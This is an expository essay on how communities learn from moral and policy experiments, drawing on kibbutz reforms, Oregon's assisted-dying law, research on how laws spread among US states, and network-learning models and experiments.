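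In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), Abramitzky found that more productive members were the most likely to leave. Members who left forfeited their share of the common property, so they had more reason to stay in a rich kibbutz than in a poor one. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept more equality, as did those with stronger ideology. After a debt crisis in the mid-1980s, many kibbutzim were no longer rich enough to keep their most skilled members. From the late 1990s on, most of them began to pay people partly or mainly according to the market value of their work.

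Kibbutzim reformed at different times, so the reform itself served as a further trial. Abramitzky and Victor Lavy (2014) compared pupils before and after it and found that schoolwork improved in the kibbutzim that reformed earlier, especially among children whose parents had less education. Apparently some pupils had studied less when studying would not raise their future income.

These findings are about what equal pay *causes*, and a socialist and a free-market economist could agree on most of them and still draw different lessons. The economist may conclude that equal pay requires too much sacrifice from talented people. The socialist can point out that skilled members could earn more by leaving only because the rest of Israel paid unequal wages. On that view, the kibbutz tested whether equality can survive next to inequality, and lasting eighty years without compulsion was impressive.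 Departures don't settle whether equal sharing is just, because a member who leaves for a higher salary may still believe that it is.

### Assisted dying in Oregon

Oregon's voters narrowly approved the Death with Dignity Act in 1994, and it took effect in October 1997 after a court challenge. It lets a doctor prescribe a lethal drug to a mentally capable adult whom two doctors expect to die within six months. The patient must ask more than once and take the drug themselves. Opponents feared that poor, uninsured and disabled people would come under pressure to die. Supporters often talked about unbearable pain.

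The state health agency has published figures for every year since, and neither side had predicted them well. In 1998, 16 people died by taking the drugs. In 2024, 376 did, which was still under 1 per cent of all deaths in Oregon. According to the agency's report for 2023, 82 per cent of those who died this way were 65 or older, 94 per cent were white and two-thirds had cancer. Nearly all had health insurance, and almost nine in ten were in hospice care. About a third of the people prescribed the drugs since 1997 never took them.

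Doctors report the patients' reasons on a checklist and can tick more than one. In 2023 they reported loss of autonomy for 92 per cent of patients and being less able to enjoy life's activities for 88 per cent. Only 34 per cent mentioned pain or the fear of it, 43 per cent feared being a burden, and 8 per cent worried about the cost of treatment.

Margaret Battin and colleagues (2007) used figures like these to look for harm to vulnerable people in Oregon and the Netherlands. They compared rates of assisted death for groups such as the poor, women, disabled people and ethnic minorities, and found a higher rate only among people with AIDS. This was direct evidence against the prediction that the law would mainly kill people whom society neglected.

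Ilora Finlay and Rob George (2011) objected to how Battin and colleagues had looked for vulnerability, because a rich, educated patient can be vulnerable if she is depressed or afraid of being a nuisance. There is some evidence for this. Linda Ganzini and colleagues (2008) interviewed 58 people in Oregon who had asked for help to die or contacted an organisation that gives it. Of the 18 who received a prescription for a lethal drug, 3 met the criteria for depression, and all 3 died by taking it. Doctors referred only 3 of the 367 people who died this way in Oregon in 2023 for a psychiatric or psychological evaluation.

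People on either side can cite the same number if they judge the reason behind it differently. To a supporter, the 92 per cent who cared about autonomy were making the kind of choice the law was meant to protect. Some disability activists take that figure as evidence that society has taught people to think needing help with washing and dressing is worse than death. The 43 per cent who feared being a burden may have been responding to pressure, or considering their families, as most people do when they make other large decisions. The checklist can't distinguish these possibilities, and the patients have died, so no one can ask them.

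Researchers can study the effects of an assisted-death law by interviewing relatives. Ganzini and colleagues (2009) interviewed 95 relatives of people in Oregon who had asked for assisted death and compared them with 63 relatives of other people who had died. They found no more depression or prolonged grief in the first group. This is useful evidence about how the law affects bereaved relatives, though any who had pressed someone to die would be unlikely to say so to an interviewer.

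### What other jurisdictions made of the record

Other places could adopt Oregon's rule almost word for word, as Washington's voters did in 2008. Some changed parts of it in light of Oregon's experience. California, for instance, shortened the wait between the patient's two spoken requests from 15 days to 48 hours in 2022, because some patients were dying or losing their faculties before they could finish the process. Supporters thought lawmakers were learning from a flaw in the rule, while opponents thought they were starting to remove the safeguards that the good record depended on.

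Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the risks of assisted dying from much the same evidence. In 2012 Lynn Smith, a trial judge in British Columbia, examined the records of Oregon, the Netherlands and Belgium, among others, and found that carefully designed safeguards could greatly reduce the risks. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on her findings when it struck down the country's ban in 2015. In January 2013 the Irish High Court ruled on a case brought by Marie Fleming, who had multiple sclerosis. It concluded that no safeguards could ensure that lonely, poor or emotionally vulnerable people would not choose to die to spare others.

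They disagreed partly about the facts. The Irish judges were alarmed by figures on Dutch and Belgian patients whose lives doctors had ended without an explicit request, and read those figures differently from Smith. But the courts also applied different standards. Smith compared the risks with those that doctors already accept when patients refuse life-saving treatment. The Irish court thought the state could ban the practice altogether if even a few people might die who shouldn't. More data from Oregon could reduce the disagreement about the size of the risk, but it couldn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

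Canada's own law then became evidence in the debate. Parliament legalised assisted dying in 2016 and let doctors administer the drug, which Oregon does not allow. In 2021 it dropped the requirement that a patient's natural death be reasonably foreseeable, though it has repeatedly postponed including people whose only condition is a mental illness. In 2024, 16,499 people had an assisted death, about 5 per cent of all deaths in the country. Opponents cite Canada as proof that a narrow law will widen. Supporters of narrow laws answer that Oregon has kept its requirement that patients be expected to die within six months for almost three decades.

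Oregon has also widened access by dropping its residence requirement, which it stopped enforcing in 2022 and repealed in 2023, so people from other states can now use the law. By January 2026, assisted dying was legal in eleven American states and the District of Columbia. In Montana, it was legal because of a 2009 court ruling. Illinois's governor signed a law in December 2025 that takes effect in September 2026, and New York's governor agreed the same month to sign one. All these states require a terminal illness and rely on patients to take the drug themselves, so Oregon is a closer comparison than Canada for other American states.

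### When a result settles something

Results were clearest when both sides had agreed beforehand that an outcome would be bad and could easily tell whether it had occurred. Nobody wanted a massacre in Antigua or a large share of uninsured patients in Oregon's statistics. When neither happened, people who had predicted these outcomes had little room to reinterpret the evidence. They usually kept their conclusion and changed their argument. Defenders of slavery talked more about sugar, and critics of Oregon's law turned from poverty to depression and subtler kinds of pressure. The new objection may still be a good one, as it probably was in Oregon, and both sides now have a narrower question to investigate.

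Disputes lasted when one side counted as a loss what the other had wanted from the start. A planter lost the labour that a freed family gained for itself, so no rise in exports could have brought them to agree. Evidence of how much people value a rule they live under can help, but only if outsiders are willing to consider it. Many outsiders who judged emancipation were unwilling to, which is why it mattered so much that freed people could withhold their labour.

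Of the three cases, communal sleeping best supports the claim that people can revise a moral principle by living under it. Kibbutz members had chosen the ideal, had good reason to want it to succeed, and gave it up voluntarily after long experience. Freed people and planters never shared a standard, and Oregon's patients die before they can report what they learned. Even on the kibbutz, the revision took most of a century. A neighbouring community that copied the children's houses in 1930 because they looked successful would have been acting on the best evidence available, but its children would still have experienced the problems that later led the kibbutz to abandon them.

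## Do communities copy what works?

Kibbutzim copied communal sleeping from one another for decades before psychologists measured its effects on infants. Other communities adopt practices before anyone knows the results, or keep them after the results turn out badly. Researchers who want to know how often this happens mostly study governments, because official records show when each one passed a law. They use the term *policy diffusion* for the spread of a law or policy from one government to others, whatever the reason.

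### Four ways a law can spread

Suppose a state bans smoking in restaurants, and two of its neighbours do the same a few years later. The neighbours may have *learned* from the first state that restaurants kept their customers and waiters breathed more easily. They may have been *competing* with it, if diners had begun to cross the border for cleaner air. They may have *imitated* it because they admired it or because the same party governed it, without looking at the results. Or a higher authority may have *coerced* them, as Congress did with the drinking age in 1984, when it threatened to withhold highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Every state had complied by 1988.

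All four explanations fit the same three dates. The states may also have acted independently, because their voters had the same worries or the same health charity lobbied all three legislatures. Some organisations send identical draft bills to legislators across the country. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, helped spread "stand your ground" laws this way. These laws let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat. Officials may also learn something from another state that has nothing to do with a law's effects, such as that the governor who signed it won re-election.

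Competing states respond to some of a law's effects, such as lost customers or tax revenue, but not to others, such as waiters' health. To detect learning, researchers need to know how the law turned out in the states that tried it first and whether those results influenced what later states did.

### From neighbours to parties

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied the spread of 602 state laws between the 1950s and 2020. They took 549 of them from an existing database of laws on subjects ranging from probation to voter registration by mail. They worried that it might miss laws economists consider important, so they also searched 11,316 economics working papers and found another 53 laws whose adoption dates they could establish.

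For each law and year, they took the states that had not yet adopted the law and estimated each one's chance of doing so:

log odds of adoption = baseline for the law + effect of the state's own features + sum of (weight × clustering score)

There is a separate clustering score for each of four ways in which states can be alike: distance, population and economy, presidential vote, and party control of the state government. Each score compares the number of earlier adopters among the most similar states with the number that chance would produce:

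clustering score = chance of fewer adopters there − chance of more adopters there

Suppose 16 states have adopted a law, and we want to predict what a state without it will do. If 5 of the 16 are among its 15 nearest states, that is about what we would expect by chance, and the score for distance is 0.01. If 10 of them are, the score is 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. The weights show how much each kind of similarity helps to predict the next adoption. DellaVigna and Kim estimated them separately for each period:

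| Similarity in | 1950s–60s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of the state | −0.19 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The last row applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both houses of the legislature. In the 2010s a state had roughly a 5 per cent chance of adopting a given law in any one year. With a weight of 0.64, raising the score for party control from 0 to 1 nearly doubles the odds of adoption, so the yearly chance rises to about 9 per cent. Over ten years at those rates, the chance of adoption would be 61 per cent instead of 40.

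DellaVigna and Kim conclude that proximity was the best predictor of adoption until 2000 and that party control has been since. Their figures support the claim about party control better than the claim about proximity. Distance clearly has the largest weight only in the 1970s, and in the 1980s both party control and similarity in population and economy have larger weights than distance. Most of the standard errors from the 1970s on are between 0.05 and 0.1, so the ranking before 2000 may be partly due to chance. The weights of the two political measures rise too much after 2000 for chance to explain the increase.

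To illustrate the change, the researchers simulated the spread of an imaginary law that California introduces in 2000. With the weights from the 1990s, it spreads mostly through the West and to a few similar states further away, such as Florida. With the weights from the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Democratic states of the Northeast, and nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

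Laws have also begun to spread faster. Of those introduced between the 1950s and the 1970s, 57 per cent had been adopted by ten states or fewer after ten years, compared with 33 per cent of those introduced since 2000. The clearest increase was in the share of laws adopted by between 11 and 20 states. DellaVigna and Kim found no significant change in the share adopted by more than 20, which usually requires support from both parties. The recent group contains only 46 laws, but the pattern suggests that a law can now spread quickly through the states one party controls and then stop. In network models, rapid spread can also end learning too early.

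### Medicaid in 1966 and 2014

States had to decide twice about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans. Federal money for the original programme became available in January 1966 and covered between 50 and 83 per cent of a state's costs. Twenty-six states joined within the first year and 37 within two, and how a state voted did not predict when it joined. Voting patterns also did not predict when counties set up food stamp programmes in the 1960s and 1970s.

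From 2014 states could expand Medicaid to adults earning up to 138 per cent of the federal poverty line. The federal government offered better terms than in 1966, paying the whole cost at first and 90 per cent later. Yet the Republican share of a state's vote now predicted very accurately when, if ever, the state would expand the programme. Republican states held back even though a larger share of their residents stood to gain coverage.

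This larger share partly reflects earlier choices, because states that had kept their Medicaid rules strict had more people left to cover. Still, the Republican states clearly didn't refuse for lack of people to help. A legislator in one of them might say that she hadn't ignored any results but objected to the goal of covering more people at public expense. Adoption dates can't show whether she ignored evidence or disagreed about values.

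### What the dates leave out

DellaVigna and Kim tested whether party control predicts adoption only because parties have become a better guide to what voters want. They added survey measures of voters' policy views to their model, along with migration between states as a rough proxy for information flow and competitive pressure. For the years since 2000, these additions reduced the weight on distance from 0.22 to 0.09, which suggests that neighbours often pass the same laws because their voters want the same things. But the weight on party control barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.55. The researchers infer that politicians are driving much of the change from above.

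They found further support in what happened when one party took full control of a state government. There were 118 such changes between 1990 and 2020. In the four years after a change, the yearly chance of adopting a law associated with the winning party rose by about 2 percentage points relative to laws associated with its rival. There was no such rise after 141 similar changes between 1950 and 1989.

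DellaVigna and Kim had no measure of how well most of the laws worked, but for many of those drawn from economics papers, they could use the papers' findings. Since 2000, the weight on party control has been about 0.6 both for 19 laws with good effects and for 18 with bad, mixed or no effects, so states seem to follow party lines whether or not a law works.

Effective laws may still spread further than ineffective ones. The model gives each law its own baseline, so if effective laws reach more states overall, the baselines absorb the difference and the weights reflect only which states adopt a law next. Many of the evaluations also came out after states had decided. And the database does not record repeals, so it can't be used to identify states that tried a law, disliked the results and dropped it.

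### Evidence that results matter

Other researchers have studied directly whether success makes a policy more likely to be copied. In 1997 Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program, which paid states to insure children whose families earned too much for Medicaid but could not afford private insurance. Each state designed its own scheme, and many adjusted theirs over the next few years. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied the changes states made between 1998 and 2001. For each pair of states in each year, he estimated how likely one was to move its policy towards the other's. Maine copying Vermont and Vermont copying Maine count separately, so fifty states make 2,450 pairs. Researchers can use this method to study which kinds of states others copy.

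Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful policies than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that lowered costs and for changes made by legislatures rather than administrative agencies. States also copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets, regardless of location. Officials may look first at results from states whose leaders they trust, so learning and political similarity can work together. Conditions for learning were unusually good because all the states were running versions of the same programme at the same time and for the same purpose.

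Officials also look for other states' results. Glick (2014), in *State policymakers tend to look for lessons from their neighbors*, examined research briefs that Dartmouth College students wrote on about 60 issues for policymakers in New Hampshire and Vermont, whose legislatures have very few staff. Nearly all the briefs mentioned other states' policies, and 80 per cent included at least one detailed case study. New England states each had 6.4 detailed studies on average, compared with 3.1 for states elsewhere. But the students cited California most often as a success, and they paid more attention to states with a record of innovation.

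New Hampshire and Vermont later implemented few of the policies in the briefs. Glick thinks officials used them more as ideas to learn from than as models to adopt whole. If so, a good deal of learning doesn't show up in adoption dates. A legislator who drops her bill after reading that a similar scheme failed in Georgia has learned from Georgia's experiment, but her decision won't appear in a database of adopted laws.

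Learning also takes time. During the pandemic, 38 states had ordered people to stay at home by 2 April 2020, about two weeks after California did so first, according to Shipan and Volden's *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*. The orders seemed sensible, but two weeks was too short to learn much about their effects. States were slower to require masks. Only a few did so in April, but most had by August, after evidence had come in from those that went first. By one estimate, early mandates in fifteen states had prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases. The governor of Texas, who had stopped local governments from requiring masks, ordered people in badly affected counties to wear them.

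Shipan and Volden treat the spread of mask mandates as an example of learning, and some of it probably was. But at about the same time, Covid cases were rising again and leading Republicans had begun to recommend masks, which could also explain the timing. When DellaVigna and Kim applied their model to 76 pandemic policies, party control was an especially strong predictor of which states would adopt them, although it had played no part in the spread of vaccination laws since 1980.

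### Telling mayors what works

Researchers can separate learning from other explanations if they decide who gets to see the results. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments with Brazilian local officials. In one, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then spend prize-draw tickets to learn what a trial in Jamaica, Colombia or the United States had found, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it, and further if the trial was large. About a quarter did not change their estimate. On average, officials responded to disappointing results as much as to encouraging ones and did not favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

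The other experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter explained that in several trials such letters had led more people to pay. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls. Among towns whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent used reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points.

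Mayors who chose to attend may have been unusually keen on new ideas, so the researchers estimated the effect of attending from the effect of being invited. Only 38 per cent of invited mayors attended. If invitations raised the use of reminders by about 4 percentage points across the whole invited group, and affected only the mayors who attended, then attending raised it among those mayors by roughly 4 divided by 0.38, or about 10 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

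The letters that Hjort and colleagues studied were easy to adopt because they were cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and mayors already wanted more tax revenue. No group of mayors was told that the letters had failed, so the mayors might have followed any recommendation from a speaker they trusted, even without evidence. The officials' balanced response to good and bad results in the other experiment makes this less likely, but that experiment concerned a different policy and measured beliefs, not actions.

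If mayors value research and act on it, it is puzzling that they had not already found these trials, which were public. Perhaps results often don't reach the people who could use them unless someone passes them on. This would support Mill's proposal that the state collect and circulate the results of many trials.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

Communities sometimes fail to adopt what works even when they have the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that tests small changes to official letters and emails. In a typical trial, a city sent its standard letter to some people with unpaid traffic fines and a simpler letter to others, then counted how many in each group paid.

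These cities adopted a new version of the letter after only 20 of the 73 trials, although they should have found it easy to act on the results. Their staff had helped to design the letters, had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand, and received a short report on the outcome. The low adoption rate conflicts with the free-riding models' assumption that governments will use a lesson once somebody has done the work of learning it.

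They paid surprisingly little attention to the results. They adopted the new version in 25 per cent of the trials where it seemed to do worse than the old one, and in 30 per cent where it did significantly better. They adopted it in 38 per cent of the third of trials with the largest effects and 17 per cent of the third with the smallest, but this difference could have been chance. With only 20 adoptions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate preference for what worked.

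Existing routines strongly influenced whether cities adopted what they had tested. If a city was already sending a letter and the trial changed its wording, the city kept a new version in 14 of 21 cases. If the trial introduced a letter where there had been none, the city kept it in only 6 of 52 cases, and otherwise usually sent nothing. Of the 15 staff members who mentioned the results years later, 14 remembered them correctly, so forgetting was not the main problem. City employees told the researchers that it would help most if leaders made adoption a priority. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities obtained about a third of the improvement available to them. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that research was more likely to persuade towns that were already sending taxpayers some kind of message.

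A government that follows the results of a trial can still go wrong if the trial was misleading. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied policy experiments by cities in China. According to DellaVigna and colleagues' summary of their findings, the choice of sites and the extra effort that politicians put in probably biased the measured effects. Suppose a job-training scheme would raise incomes by 2 per cent in an ordinary city. Officials try it in a thriving city where incomes would have grown 3 points faster than elsewhere anyway, and an ambitious mayor adds staff who raise them by another 2 points. The trial appears to show a gain of 7 per cent, but an ordinary city that copies the scheme without the extra staff would gain only 2 per cent. Choosing sites at random would prevent officials from favouring thriving cities, but an ambitious mayor would still have a reason to add staff, because he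 would know that his superiors were watching.

### When voters disagree about the goal

Most of this evidence concerns goals that hardly anyone disputed, such as insuring poor children or collecting taxes people already owed. Shipan and Volden count a policy as good if its benefits exceed its costs, if it achieves its goals or if it follows best practice. They recognise that a religious conservative and a secular liberal may still disagree about a law restricting abortion. If such a law fully achieves its goal, the liberal will think it worse for that reason.

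DellaVigna and Kim ran into this problem when they sorted laws by effectiveness. One of the economics papers, on laws that require teenagers to get a parent's consent for an abortion, treated a fall in abortions as a probable sign of more unintended births and of harm to the teenagers. DellaVigna and Kim adopted that view, but an opponent of abortion would have counted the same laws as successes.

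Party control has become much more important for non-economic laws, the group that includes most moral disputes. Its weight for these laws was zero in the 1950s to 1970s and has been 0.58 since 2000. For economic laws it was about 0.43 in both periods, though it dipped in between. The non-economic group also includes many laws on subjects like transport and schools, so these figures are only a rough guide to moral questions.

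Copying within a party can still be a reasonable way to learn, since Gaus's argument implied that communities learn most from others who share some of their values. Officials who support assisted dying can use Oregon's experience to set a better waiting period, as officials in California did. Legislators who think assisted dying is wrong don't need that lesson, but they could still learn from Oregon's record on vulnerable patients. When each party studies only the states it governs, its members can improve their methods but rarely see results that might make them reconsider their goals.

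Moral learning may also happen without showing up in adoption dates. Massachusetts began to marry same-sex couples in 2004. By the time the Supreme Court required every state to do so in 2015, about three dozen already did, most of them because courts had ordered it, so the dates largely reflect coercion. Public opinion changed greatly over the same years. Some people surely changed their minds after seeing how married couples they knew were doing, while others may have followed their friends or favourite television programmes.

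### When copying tracks results

Governments seem most likely to copy a policy that works when they already want what it achieves, have time to see the results and can fit it into something they already do. Moral reforms rarely meet all these conditions. Ending slavery or legalising assisted dying means setting up new institutions, and the American cities usually did not keep using even a new letter. Communities may learn more easily from one another how to improve a reform they have already accepted than whether to accept it.

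Even a weak preference for success could matter if communities copied one another often enough. Suppose good and bad versions of a practice start out equally common. In each round, communities copy 30 per cent of the good versions they see and 25 per cent of the bad ones, much as the cities did with their letters, and the copies replace the versions already there. The ratio of good versions to bad then grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, and after 12 rounds about 90 per cent of the versions are good. If each round lasts ten years, this change takes 120 years.

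But the calculation assumes that everyone can copy from everyone else. If Democratic states copy only Democratic states and Republican states only Republican ones, a good version that appears on one side will never reach the other. On a moral question, the two sides may not even agree on which versions are good.

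## Does slow and local spread make the learning better?

When every community can copy every other, mistaken verdicts can spread as widely as good practices. If the first community to try a new rule has bad luck and all the others hear about it, they may all reject the rule before anyone has tested it properly. This is *premature convergence*, in which everyone settles on one option before better ones have had a fair trial. Some philosophers and economists think communities can avoid it by hearing less about one another's results. Their evidence comes from mathematical models, computer simulations and laboratory games, and the findings depend heavily on how they set up the problem.

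### How one unlucky trial can end the search

The standard model extends the two-armed bandit, which Strumpf applied to regional policies, to a network of players. Each player chooses between two slot machines. All the players know how often one of the machines pays out, and each sees only the results of the players it is linked to.

Suppose six communities send quarrelling neighbours to a judge, and everyone knows from long experience that this ends half of the quarrels for good. A new rule would send them to a mediator instead. Mediation would end 60 per cent of quarrels, but the communities don't know whether the figure is 60 or 40 per cent. Each gives 0.6 credence to the higher figure, so it expects mediation to end 52 per cent of quarrels and is willing to try it.

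One community goes first. It tries mediation on ten quarrels and reports that four ended for good. *Bayes's rule* gives the amount by which everyone who hears this should change their minds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that mediation is good divided by the probability that it is bad. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results if mediation is good divided by their probability if it is bad. A success is 1.5 times as likely if mediation is good (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is bad. With four successes and six failures,

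likelihood ratio = 1.5^(4 − 6) = 1.5^(−2) ≈ 0.44

The old odds were 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The new odds are about 0.67, so credence in the good case falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A community with that credence expects mediation to succeed only 48 per cent of the time, so it goes back to its judges.

Even a good rule has about a 17 per cent chance of a run this poor (four successes or fewer). If all six communities hear the report, all six give up mediation. They will never find out they were wrong, because nobody is using mediation any more and the judges' results don't show how well it works.

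Suppose the communities form a ring and each hears only from the two next to it. The pioneer and its two neighbours give up mediation, but the other three still have a credence of 0.6 and keep testing it. If each of those three has a typical run of six successes in ten, the pioneer's neighbours return to a credence of 0.6 and try mediation again. If the two neighbours then have typical runs too, the pioneer's credence rises to about 0.77, and it also tries mediation again.

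The ring has a disadvantage if mediation is in fact worse than the judges. A pioneer is then much more likely to have four or fewer successes, with a probability of 63 per cent. Given what the communities believed at the start, they would be right to give up in about 72 per cent of the cases where this happens. In those cases, three communities in the ring keep using mediation, which ends one fewer quarrel in every ten than their judges would.

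### Rings, wheels and complete networks

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced this kind of model in 1998. They showed that learners in an endless line who each see only the neighbours on either side are certain to settle on the better option, given mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. But if everyone can also see the results of a "royal family", the learners are no longer certain to do so, because one run of bad luck in the royal family can mislead everybody at once.

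In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated small groups of scientists choosing between a familiar treatment and a slightly better new one. He compared a ring, a complete network in which everyone sees everyone's results, and a wheel, which is a ring with one member whose results all the others can see. Groups in a ring were the most likely to settle on the better treatment, and groups in a complete network were the least likely. With ten scientists, the whole group settled on it in about 97 per cent of runs in a ring and about 89 per cent in a complete network.

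He also tested every possible network of three to six scientists. With fewer links, the scientists found the better treatment more often but took longer. In dense networks, a bad result changed more minds at once, and the scientists held less extreme opinions, so less evidence was needed to change them. When only one of six scientists was still testing the new treatment, the chance that nobody would test it in the next round was almost three times as high in a complete network as in the most reliable network.

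In a 2010 extension of the model, Zollman found that a group can also avoid giving up too early if its members start with strong opinions. Stubbornness made complete networks more reliable, because their members saw all the evidence but did not react to it too quickly. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that groups need *transient diversity*, differences in practice that last long enough for people to test the options and then give way to agreement.

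His historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea three decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. A later analysis of the ulcer literature disputes that this episode shows harm from too much communication, and argues that other examples may be hard to find in the history of science.

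### When the benefit disappears

Zollman's old treatment succeeded 50 per cent of the time and his new one 50.1 per cent. He believed that the ring would do better whatever the difference between them. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with larger differences, at least 10,000 times per setting, and found that the ring's advantage soon vanished as the difference grew (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). The table gives their results for ten scientists who each treat 1,000 patients a round. The middle column shows how often the better treatment will look worse in a single round, which explains why the advantage shrinks.

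| Success rate of the better treatment | Chance of fewer than 500 successes in 1,000 | Ring's advantage in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | about 8 points |
| 51% | 25% | under 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | none |

The ring also helped larger groups less, even when the treatments were as close as in Zollman's simulations. With 100 scientists, those in the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs, and those in the ring found it in every run. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, to gain less than one percentage point. The ring's advantage was greater when each scientist saw fewer patients per round, because small samples mislead more often.

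Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse links make a group more reliable only when learning is hard because there are few learners, little data and nearly equal options. Otherwise, sparse links only slow the learning. In the mediation example, the options are fairly far apart, so the risk of wrongly giving up comes from the small sample. If the pioneer had tried mediation on 100 quarrels instead of ten, that risk would have been under 2 per cent.

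It is hard to say whether moral trials fall within this narrow range. They often have few learners and little data, since only a handful of communities may try a new marriage law, and each has its own history. But the options may not be close. Free labour, for example, was much better for workers than slavery. When two options are almost equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm. In Zollman's simulations, a group that settled on the worse treatment had one fewer success per thousand patients. The case for sparse links is therefore strongest when a reform has large benefits that are easy to miss in small, noisy trials.

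Free riding may be a further reason to limit links. Zollman's scientists always use the treatment they currently think best and never wait for others to test it. In *Experimentation in Networks* (2024), the economists Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn model learners who look ahead and can rely on their neighbours to make discoveries. The more neighbours these learners can observe, the less they experiment, so a denser network produces less information overall. But they are best off with an intermediate number of links, because with too few, discoveries don't reach enough of them.

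### Two paths to a better medicine

A bandit has only a few options, but communities can also invent new ones by building on what they already do. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, studied this with a computer game. They recruited 144 students in Montpellier and put them in groups of six. Each player had 72 attempts to make a medicine against an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients, and earned more money for better medicines.

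The players started with six ingredients, which allowed 56 combinations. Two of these each unlocked a new ingredient that started a separate path, A or B, with further ingredients to unlock. After three steps, a player could get further only by combining the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

After every attempt, players in half of the groups saw what all five others had made. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's work. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

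None of the 12 fully connected groups got to the third step on both paths, but 7 of the 12 partly connected groups did. If the two arrangements were equally good, a gap this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such experiments. All seven groups went on to combine the two paths.

The fully connected groups did better at first. But when someone found a new ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two attempts, so the whole group followed the same path. Nobody had a reason to start again on the other path, because that would have meant accepting worse medicines for a while. On average, these groups stopped improving after 35 attempts.

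Moral reforms can also do more good together. A wife gains little from the right to keep her own wages if she can't leave a violent husband, or from the right to divorce if she has no money. If one province had developed the first reform and its neighbour the second, both could gain from contact. Other reforms don't combine so well. For example, a community can't require daily prayer and also leave people free not to pray.

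Isolation did not always help in the game. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but the less successful pairs switched to the leading path after contact, before both paths were finished. Derex and Boyd also warn that copying was unusually easy in the game. In real life, small isolated groups can lose skills altogether, so Derex and Boyd expect some intermediate amount of contact to be best.

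They add that separation should help only if ideas spread between groups more slowly than groups come up with them. Suppose three groups live in separate valleys, and each would find an improvement of its own every ten years. If ideas take fifty years to cross the mountains, each group can build up about five improvements of its own before it learns what the others have done. If ideas take one year, the other groups will probably follow the first one to improve before they have found anything themselves. Because the ratio of the two speeds is what matters, the faster spread of laws among American states is less of a problem if states also develop new laws faster.

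### Why other experiments disagree

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran a similar experiment with eight different networks and found the opposite. Their players searched a map for the most valuable spot, and the groups whose networks spread information fastest did best. Derex and Boyd think the different tasks explain the conflicting results. On the map, players could move from any spot to any other, so a group stuck in a poor area could escape in one move. In the medicine game, players could reach the best options only through a series of earlier discoveries.

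Some moral and political choices are like the map. A legislature can change the waiting period for assisted dying from 15 days to two without trying every number in between. Other choices are more like the medicine game. A society that has organised farming around sharecropping has built up debts, laws and habits that make another system hard to adopt. Early agreement is more dangerous in that case, because changing course later is much harder.

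In a later study with more skilled participants and more realistic problems, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) asked 180 data scientists to choose which variables to use in statistical models. One problem was to predict a company's weekly sales using any combination of 14 variables, which allowed 16,384 possible models. Each of eight trials compared two groups working on the same problem from the same starting points. Members of one group could all see each other's work, while members of the other were linked in a ring and saw only the work of their four nearest neighbors.

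After the first round, the connected groups' models were 69 per cent better on average, because 64 per cent of their members immediately copied the best model available. By the end of the 15 rounds, the sparser group had found a better model in all eight trials. In four trials it found the best possible model, which no connected group did.

The sparser groups did better even though their members spent about the same share of their turns trying new models as members of the connected groups did. Members of the connected groups were mostly making small changes to the same model, while members of the sparser groups started from different ones and found 36 per cent more distinct models.

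The rules of this study favoured sparse networks. Players could change only one variable at a time, and if a change made their model worse, the system restored the old one. A group that had settled on a mediocre model therefore had little chance of leaving it. Communities may be in a similar position if voters punish any reform that makes things worse at first, even one that would later lead to something better.

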